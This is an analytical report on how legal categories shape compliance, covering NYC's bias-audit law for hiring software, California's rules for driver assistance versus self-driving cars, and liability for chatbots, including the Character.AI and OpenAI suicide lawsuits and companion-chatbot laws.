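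Suppose a company receives 200 applications for an office job in Manhattan. Its software scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and a recruiter scores each applicant's experience and writing sample. The table shows how the company's legal position depends on how it uses the résumé score. The first and fifth rows follow examples in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

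| How the company uses the software | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores | Yes | The score is the only factor |
| Counts the score for 50%, experience for 30% and writing for 20% | Yes | The score has the most weight |
| Counts the score for 40%, experience for 40% and writing for 20% | Apparently not | Equal weight is not more weight |
| Counts the score for 30%, experience for 40% and writing for 30% | No | Experience has more weight |
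| Has the recruiter choose ten people, then lets the software remove poor fits | Yes | The software overrules the recruiter |
| Shows the recruiter the ranking but lets them choose anyone | Unclear | It depends on how much the recruiter relies on the ranking |

The company can take its tool out of the regulated category without changing any code by cutting the score's weight from 50% to 30%. It can also try to do so by letting the recruiter overrule the ranking, since the rule covers software that overrules people. But if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking, the score may still count more than any other factor, in which case the company would still need an audit.

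The rule also gives no method for measuring weight. Suppose the software's scores range from 10 to 95, while a recruiter gives everyone between 60 and 70 for both experience and writing. With the weights in the fourth row, the software's score can separate two applicants by up to 25.5 points, compared with 4 for experience and 3 for writing. The software would largely decide who gets an interview, although its assigned weight is lower than that of experience. An employer could honestly report the software's weight as 30% without noticing this.

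Wright and colleagues expected some employers and their lawyers to look for ways to avoid the law, but they could not see from outside a company how much weight it gave a score. They recommend defining the category by the system's purpose, so the law would cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking. The EU takes roughly this approach.

### Why a missing audit proves little

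In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool at all. It may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them where the students did not look. A missing notice could also mean the employer sends notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where outsiders can confirm that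 some employers comply but cannot identify those that do not.

An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law without knowing which software the employer uses and how much weight it gives the output. Only the employer and perhaps its vendor know this. The city keeps no public register of audits, and an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to publish its reasoning or register the tool. In the EU, an exempt provider must register the tool.

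The 18 reports don't show what share of employers using covered tools posted an audit, because the number using such tools is unknown. The share would be 6% if 300 of the 391 employers used them, but 90% if only 20 did. The sample also consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouse or retail jobs.

The researchers also emailed employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had withdrawn them from hiring for New York jobs to comply. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's human reviewers choose, which nobody has measured.

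Some employers seemed confused about which tools the law covered, or keen to hedge. One published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. If that was right, the law did not require the audit. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but not relying solely on a tool does not exempt an employer that gives the tool's score the most weight.

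### Audits that employers kept private

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, as Wright and colleagues report. The auditors did not say how many clients did this, so their accounts cannot show how common the practice is.

The published results are consistent with employers selectively publishing favorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, while auditors said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city. Poor measurement could also explain why so few published ratios were low. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that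 the city's guidance was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick data that gave excellent results.

An employer has a reason to keep a bad audit private, because publishing it could help a rejected applicant or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, bring a case. Local Law 144 offers no safe harbour from such cases. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500 in city fines. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, although one settlement they cite, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023, was for $365,000. On those two figures alone, publishing and settling a case would look cheaper than a full year of fines, so withholding a bad audit makes most sense for an employer that doubts the city will ever fine it.

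Employers that audited covered tools but withheld the results had little doubt that the law applied to those tools. They had also done some safety work, since an audit can reveal a bias that the employer then corrects. It is unclear from the auditors' accounts whether these employers corrected any bias.

### Missing data on race and sex

An auditor needs applicants' race and sex to calculate impact ratios from an employer's records. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients did not collect data on ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive", and that these clients then wrongly claimed their tools could not be biased. Groves and colleagues point out that federal regulations already require employers to keep anonymised demographic records of their hiring.

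This is only weak evidence that legal doubt discourages bias testing, because the clients may have feared breaking privacy or discrimination law, or they may just have found the questions awkward. Auditors also faced obstacles unrelated to the law on demographic data. Some vendors refused to release information about their systems, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers kept auditors from getting the data they needed.

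Under the department's June 2023 guidance, an employer without enough historical data can use test data, and the department sets no standards for producing it. An employer nervous about asking applicants for their race can therefore get an audit without asking. But the audit may reveal little about how the tool treats that employer's own applicants.

The guidance also bars auditors from using inferred demographic data, such as guesses based on applicants' names. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the practice continued. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split between men and women because the national population is split that way. An audit based on that assumption could not detect whether the tool favoured men.

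The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not appear to have changed its position since. Its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to the original rule and guidance and to presentations from 2023. The required audit does not cover disability, so the city law gives employers no reason to collect disability information and does not address whether they may.

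### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

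The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as auditors' independence and data quality. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the comparison shows that the department missed faults in published audits, but it provides no evidence about employers that published none.

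The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

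The department's commissioner at the time had already told the city council that the agency lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, also described an "education-first approach" and said that the department had not received many complaints. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test complaints were misrouted and applicants often cannot tell that an employer has used a tool.

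Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that the department as a whole has become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff.

### Weak enforcement or an unclear category

Weak enforcement explains many of the missing audits. Employers that withheld an audit of a covered tool knew enough to comply and chose not to. Others had little reason to pay for an audit, since ignoring the law can be cheapest when a penalty is unlikely. Groves and colleagues report that some clients first asked whether an audit was a good use of resources.

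The 23 employers that said the law did not apply to them are harder to interpret, because they did not say they were unsure and many may have been right. An employer that gives a score only 10% of the weight is clearly exempt, so it lacks an audit because the law's definition is narrow, not because it is unclear. The interviewees blamed much of the lack of audits on this narrow definition, saying that most companies considered their tools exempt.

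The category also makes enforcement harder. Applicants cannot see how much weight a tool's score carries, so they cannot complain about it, and the department would need internal records or interviews to prove that a stated weight of 30% was really 60%. More staff would help, but much of this work would be unnecessary if the law classified tools by their purpose.

Weak enforcement and a narrow definition seem to explain why few employers post audits better than honest doubt about whether the law applies, although nobody knows how many employers each explanation covers. If many more employers posted audits under Levine while the rule stayed the same, that would be good evidence that weak enforcement had been the main obstacle.

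### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI act was broader than New York City's law. It would have imposed duties on developers and users of systems that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as whether a person gets a job, a home or a loan. The state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new act is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Companies that waited to prepare for the 2024 act therefore avoided spending money on duties that never applied.

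Under Colorado's new act, much depends on whether an automated system materially influences a decision. A résumé score that counts for 30% is exempt in New York if experience counts for 40%, but it could easily be material in Colorado. An employer would have to reduce the score's role much further to be confident of avoiding the Colorado law. But "material" is vaguer than New York's "more than any other criterion", so an honest employer near the line may be less sure whether the law applies.

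Colorado's draft rules of October 2026 include a presumption about material influence. A legal presumption normally leaves the other side to disprove it, so a company might have to show that its system did not materially influence a decision. In New York, by contrast, an employer that says nothing gets the benefit of the doubt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption to match the statute.

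The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind later enforcement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI challenged the earlier act in court. Commenting later the same month, the Chamber still treated 1 January as the date to prepare for. It expected the final rules only shortly before then, so an employer that waits to learn whether its résumé software is covered would have very little time to comply.

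## Driver assistance or self-driving car

An employer in New York City may avoid the bias audit law if a recruiter's judgement outweighs the software's score. Similarly, a carmaker can stay outside California's autonomous vehicle rules if a person has to watch the road. Once the car can drive without a person watching, even if only on certain roads, its maker needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

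### Where Level 2 ends

California bases its boundary between driver assistance and self-driving cars on the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Level 0 has no automation, and Level 1 automates either steering or speed. Level 2 automates both, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to steer or brake at any moment. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in set conditions, including watching the road, but the driver must take over when prompted. Level 4 doesn't need a driver ready to take over within its set conditions, and Level 5 could drive anywhere.

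Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane ahead. At Level 2, the driver must notice it, even if the car usually brakes by itself. At Level 3, the system must notice it, and the driver may be reading email. The levels describe what the driver and the system are each responsible for, not how much the system can do. A Level 2 car may attempt a whole trip across a city, while a Level 3 car handles only slow traffic on a highway.

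California Vehicle Code *§ 38750* applies to Levels 3 to 5 and excludes cars that only have aids such as automatic emergency braking. The testing rule in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, to test the car under controlled conditions first, and to describe its safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Before applying to deploy a light vehicle commercially, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). None of these requirements apply at Level 2, which the DMV does not license or regulate, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

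The level also affects liability, though the division is less clear. WardsAuto describes Level 3 as the point where legal responsibility for driving shifts to the vehicle under specific conditions. At Level 2 the driver keeps that responsibility, but an injured person can still argue that the system was defective. Federal law on safety defects covers both kinds of system, according to *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

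### Uber's supervised cars

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without a testing permit. The California DMV ordered it to stop the same day, Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports. Uber refused two days later, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). The dispute was over the definition of an autonomous vehicle, which covered cars able to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Uber argued that it needed no permit because people partly operated its cars, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* explains, although it promoted the same cars to the public as self-driving.

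Uber's reading would have exempted almost every prototype, because companies put a person in a test car when they do not yet trust the system. The testing permit would have applied only to cars that had nearly finished testing. California's current rule excludes that reading: a person monitoring a test vehicle does not change its category, and a car can count as autonomous if its maker designed it "with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above.

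On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles, and invited the company to apply for a permit, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016). Uber had already warned that it might move the cars to places with friendlier rules, as KQED's *Uber to State* reports. It took them off California's roads and moved them to Arizona.

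The permit fee is unlikely to explain Uber's refusal, since a permit for 16 cars would cost $3,650 at today's rates. A permit also brings insurance and reporting duties, and a company that wants to change the rules may see some value in refusing to accept them. CapRadio reports that when Uber stopped the pilot, it promised to redouble its efforts to develop "workable statewide rules". This suggests that Uber wanted different rules, but it does not show how much that aim influenced its refusal to apply.

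### What Tesla told the regulator

Tesla avoided a similar dispute by telling the DMV what its software could not do. In October 2020 it released Autosteer on City Streets, which it also called Full Self-Driving. In a letter to the company, NHTSA (2021) said the feature lets a car drive to a chosen destination, obeying traffic signals and turning at intersections.

That November, Tesla wrote to the DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to static objects, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December, it added that it expected no changes that would "shift the responsibility" for the whole driving task to the system, as quoted by The Deep Dive. The full release would therefore stay at Level 2.

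The California DMV (2021) released notes of a call with Tesla that March. The pilot then had 824 cars in 37 states, 753 with employees and 71 with other people, and they had covered about 153,000 miles. The DMV asked about a public message from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on reaching Level 5 by the end of the year. Tesla's CJ Moore answered that the message did not match engineering reality and that moving to a higher level would take something like one or two million miles per driver intervention.

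Tesla's pilot was far too small to show that drivers intervened less than once per million miles. Even with no interventions, Tesla would have needed about three million miles of driving to show this with 95% confidence. Level 2 was therefore a fair description of the software in 2021, as well as the cheaper category for Tesla.

The classification affected who could test the software. Tesla told the DMV that it had phoned each early participant to explain the feature's limits. For the planned expansion to about 1,600 participants, it intended to replace the calls with a video and screen new participants using their driving data. Under the current testing rule, a permit holder must certify to the DMV that every test driver is competent.

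The classification also affected what the state learned. Tesla recorded video when the software failed or switched off, events Moore called "disengagements". Companies with testing permits had to report their disengagements, but Tesla did not have to report the ones from its pilot. The public may have lost less information than this suggests. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV has since dropped disengagement reports because they gave little insight into safety, and now asks for reports of system failures instead.

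The DMV did not dispute Tesla's classification. In April 2021 it noted Tesla's promise to seek permits if the company developed a Level 3 feature, and warned that public misunderstanding of the technology could have "tragic consequences". The DMV relied heavily on Tesla to recognise when a system was reaching Level 3. Tesla had told the DMV that its test drivers would know this well before a release.

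### Mercedes-Benz asks for Level 3

Unlike Tesla, Mercedes-Benz applied for a permit in the automated driving category. In 2023 it became the first company that California authorised to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public, according to the California DMV. The system, Drive Pilot, could operate only on designated highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit also excluded construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog, ArenaEV reports.

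Within those limits, drivers could do other things until the car told them to take over, according to Fortune (2024). They could not sleep or hide their faces from the car's cameras, because the system depended on being able to get their attention. Mercedes accepted much narrower conditions of use than Tesla in return for letting the driver look away.

| | Uber, 2016 | Tesla, 2020–21 | Mercedes-Benz, from 2023 |
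|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the category | Supervised, so no permit | Level 2, so no permit | Level 3, with a permit |
| Who watched the road | A person in the car | Employees and selected customers | The system, with a driver on call |
| Where it could drive | San Francisco streets | City streets in many states | Certain highways, by day, up to 40 mph |
| Crash reports due under the federal order | None, as the order did not yet exist | Serious crashes, from 2021 | A wider range of crashes |

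Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from its updated S-Class. The system was expensive to build, and customers had to pay $2,500 a year for a feature that worked on few roads, according to InsideEVs. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes had reassessed the American regulatory environment and the value to customers. The company is replacing Drive Pilot with a system it calls "Level 2++", which it plans to launch across the United States. SAE has no such level, so the new system is legally Level 2.

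BMW is also discontinuing its Level 3 system because demand is too weak to make it profitable, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). State-by-state approval probably made Level 3 less attractive to Mercedes, but weak demand would have hurt Level 3 under any rules. Mercedes knew which category Drive Pilot was in, so its retreat is evidence about the burdens of that category, not about classification uncertainty.

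### Crash reports on both sides of the line

NHTSA made the boundary less important in 2021 by ordering named companies to report crashes at Level 2 as well as at Levels 3 to 5. A crash can qualify if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the system switched off at the last moment. The following duties have applied since June 2025.

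| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Certain lesser crashes with property damage | No report | Monthly report |

Before June 2025, companies had to report tow-away crashes at Level 2 too, and had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA estimates that the new version of the order takes companies about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,300. But the regulator no longer learns through the order about less severe Level 2 crashes, which could give early warning of a fault.

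NHTSA also notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some companies had trouble with the categories, reporting a Level 2 system as an automated driving system or the reverse.

The published crash counts cannot be used to rank carmakers by safety. Companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. A maker whose cars transmit detailed data also learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer reports. If two makers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 90 and the other of 30, the better-informed maker looks three times as dangerous. Since a company has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it, the order gives carmakers little reason to collect better data.

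California does not have its own requirement to report crashes involving Level 2 systems. A state bill, SB 572, would have created one if the federal government withdrew its order, but a committee held back the bill in August 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 572*, 2025).

### Tesla's product names and the 2026 rules

California acted against Tesla over its advertising rather than the classification of its cars. In December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative law judge had proposed suspending the company's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day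 California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla argued the DMV had known about the names for years.

Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. Neither step required a change in the software. Clearer names may still make some drivers more careful, but the DMV's announcement includes no evidence on this.

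A medical claim can turn a health app into a regulated device, but Tesla's claims about autonomy broke advertising law without moving its cars out of the Level 2 category. California's 2026 rules could give such claims more weight in classification, because the DMV may now use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources, to decide whether a car is autonomous. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed this approach, along with the wording about a car's design goal. A chief executive's promise of full autonomy could therefore count as evidence, although the statute still requires the technology to meet the definition of Level 3 or higher.

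California's 2026 rules mostly raise the requirements for companies already in the autonomous category. Permit holders must report hard braking, system failures and miles travelled, and police can issue notices to a manufacturer when its car breaks a traffic law. The rules also allow heavy trucks for the first time, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is preparing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Stricter duties for autonomous vehicles give carmakers another reason to sell supervised systems.

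### Does a supervising driver make the car safer?

An attentive driver can catch errors that the software misses, and in 2020 Tesla's software missed a lot. Staying attentive gets harder as the software improves. If a system needs help once every 5,000 miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year must watch closely the whole time in order to step in two or three times, at moments the owner can't predict.

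Even paid safety drivers can fail to watch the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by a phone. A California permit would have made Uber answerable to a regulator for how it chose and trained its safety drivers. It would not necessarily have prevented the crash, because California also relies on safety drivers in the first stage of testing.

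Recent crashes raise the same concern about ordinary drivers. NHTSA is investigating comma.ai's driving software, openpilot, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). An attentive driver would often see a stopped vehicle in time, so inattention is a plausible cause, but an open investigation does not establish it. Five crashes also provide little evidence about the risk per mile.

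To find out whether Level 2 systems prevent more crashes than they cause, researchers would need crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads, with the system on and off. The federal reports do not provide these rates because they omit miles driven. A raw comparison with ordinary driving would also mislead if people use the systems mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

The Level 2 classification moves responsibility to the driver whether or not the driver is watching. Supervision reduces risk only if the maker also works to keep the driver attentive or to keep the system off roads it cannot handle. Drive Pilot had both kinds of limit, but no good crash comparison shows how much they helped. California required a permit for Drive Pilot, yet a carmaker can sell a system that attempts far harder roads without a DMV permit, as long as the carmaker tells the driver to keep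 watching.

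## Chatbots: product, publisher or companion

A carmaker can leave the driver responsible for watching the road, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. Whether the company is legally responsible for them depends largely on how courts classify a chatbot. American courts faced a similar question about online services in the 1990s, and their rulings gave those services a reason not to check what users posted.

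### CompuServe, Prodigy and Section 230

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a newsletter's competitor sued CompuServe, an early online service, claiming that the newsletter had defamed it. An outside firm distributed the newsletter through CompuServe, which did not review it before it appeared. A federal court in New York therefore ruled for CompuServe, treating it like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book said.

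Its rival Prodigy marketed itself as a family service. It published content guidelines, screened messages for offensive words and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York state court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher. Publishers are responsible for defamatory statements much as the writers are.

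Suppose users post ten defamatory messages a day and a service's moderators would catch eight. If the service moderates, it risks liability as a publisher for the two it misses. If it never checks messages, all ten stay up, but it has a good defence to every claim. The company can therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating, even though moderation would benefit the public.

Congress removed this penalty in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and a service that removes objectionable material in good faith has separate protection. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the law protected even a service that knew about a defamatory post. The court reasoned that making services liable for posts they knew about would discourage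 them from investigating.

### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 protects a service only from claims over information from another "information content provider". *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) notes that the statute defines that term to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes an answer seems to fit the definition. The company could reply that the model only remixes other people's words, but *Defamation by chatbot*, a lawyer's commentary in the Daily Journal, points out that human speakers also rearrange words they have learned and are still liable for defamation. Liability is harder to assign when users manipulate a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Reason reports that the law professor Eric Goldman has suggested courts might treat the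 model and the user as some kind of co-creators.

Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) describes two rulings from March 2026 in which a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, distinguished between writing fraudulent investment advertisements and spreading them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 protected the company.

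The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway in June. They had argued that Meta helped create false statements that led people to buy shares, which amounted to a securities fraud claim, and a federal statute barred them from bringing it under state law. A company treated as the author of a text can therefore lose one defence but gain another.

Stan (2026) wrote in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Bouck* does not support so broad a claim, because it concerned an advertising tool and the ruling came at the first stage of the case. In August, the law firm Crowell & Moring still considered the treatment of newer generative products an open question.

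Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises that platforms wanting to keep their immunity should avoid prompts, rewrites and default settings that steer output according to its content. A company that followed this literally might hesitate to steer a model away from encouraging self-harm, which would recreate Prodigy's problem. The firm also recommends documenting guardrails against invented facts, so it is not advising clients to abandon safeguards. Leaving output unsteered would probably preserve very little immunity for a chatbot that writes every answer itself.

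### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app for conversations with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants argued mainly that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was not a product.

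On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected both arguments for the time being in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so it did not find that the app caused the death.

The court agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But it was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how it resembled them. The court drew on a Supreme Court justice's question about whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a language model decides what to remove. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character.AI had cited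 a long line of cases in which courts dismissed similar claims against media companies, including some over suicides.

Whether a chatbot is a product matters because, under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Courts usually do not count ideas and words as products. The Florida court therefore treated Character.AI as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the human mannerisms programmed into characters.

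Age checks are easy to classify as design, since engineers can add them without changing the model. A character's nervous "Uhm" is harder to classify because it is both a design choice and part of what the character says. The model's replies are even harder to classify. Courts in design cases often ask whether the maker could have used a safer alternative, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that developers cannot trace a particular reply to specific programming.

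In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal early. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Television station KEYT reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but that the terms were not immediately available.

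No jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the order, which does not bind other judges. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope. By settling, the defendants avoided a more authoritative ruling that might have gone against them, and left the rest of the industry without one.

### The cases against OpenAI

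OpenAI is now the main defendant. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 lawsuits against it as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. OpenAI's filings, however, call ChatGPT a "software-based service", National Law Review reports. Precedents from social media support both sides. One California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product.

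OpenAI makes the same argument in Florida, where it is defending three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company either (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge let another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, proceed alongside the state cases.

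Calling ChatGPT a service requires no change to its features, but it would not end the litigation, because injured people can sue a service provider for negligence. Eight state attorneys general avoided the classification problem in October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. A court can decide whether a company misled its customers without deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

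### Companion chatbot laws

Some states have instead created a category with duties that apply before anyone is hurt. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. As enacted, it excludes:

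- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

An operator must have a protocol to prevent suicidal content and refer users in crisis to help. It must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

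New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes customer service bots and systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. The table applies both definitions to a general assistant and to a blacksmith character in a fantasy game.

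| Version | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant used only to analyse a firm's documents | Excluded | Excluded |
| Assistant that chats about anything but forgets each conversation | Unclear, as it may not sustain a relationship | Probably not covered |
| The same assistant with memory and a warm manner | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| The same assistant, now asking unprompted how the user feels after a break-up | Probably covered | Probably covered, unless its main purpose is efficiency or research |
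| Blacksmith that discusses only swords and quests | Excluded | Probably not covered |
| Blacksmith that will also discuss the player's day at school | Not excluded; covered if it can sustain a human-like relationship | Probably not covered |
| Blacksmith that remembers the player's troubles and asks about them | Probably covered | Probably covered |

Memory is the feature most likely to bring a general assistant under California's definition of a companion chatbot. In New York, it is asking unprompted emotional questions. A developer could remove either feature and keep most of the product, but it is less clear that users would be safer. Megan Garcia, in Senate testimony (Garcia (2025)), criticised memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", but memory could also help a chatbot notice that a user has mentioned suicide three times in a week.

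Under California's game exclusion, a game character that responds sympathetically when a player mentions self-harm may be discussing a forbidden topic, which could bring the game under the law. The developer's safest course is probably to have the game, rather than the character, display a fixed message with a crisis line. A developer could also keep the exclusion by blocking the topic, but the player would then get no help.

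### What the companies changed

Chatbot companies made many safety changes between 2024 and early 2026, most of them soon after a lawsuit, a news report or a new law.

| Date | Change | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis pop-ups and a reminder after an hour of use | Garcia sued that week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s | Families in Texas sued that week |
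| August 2025 | Meta says its chatbots will avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers | Reuters had published leaked rules two weeks earlier |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Raine's parents had sued in August |
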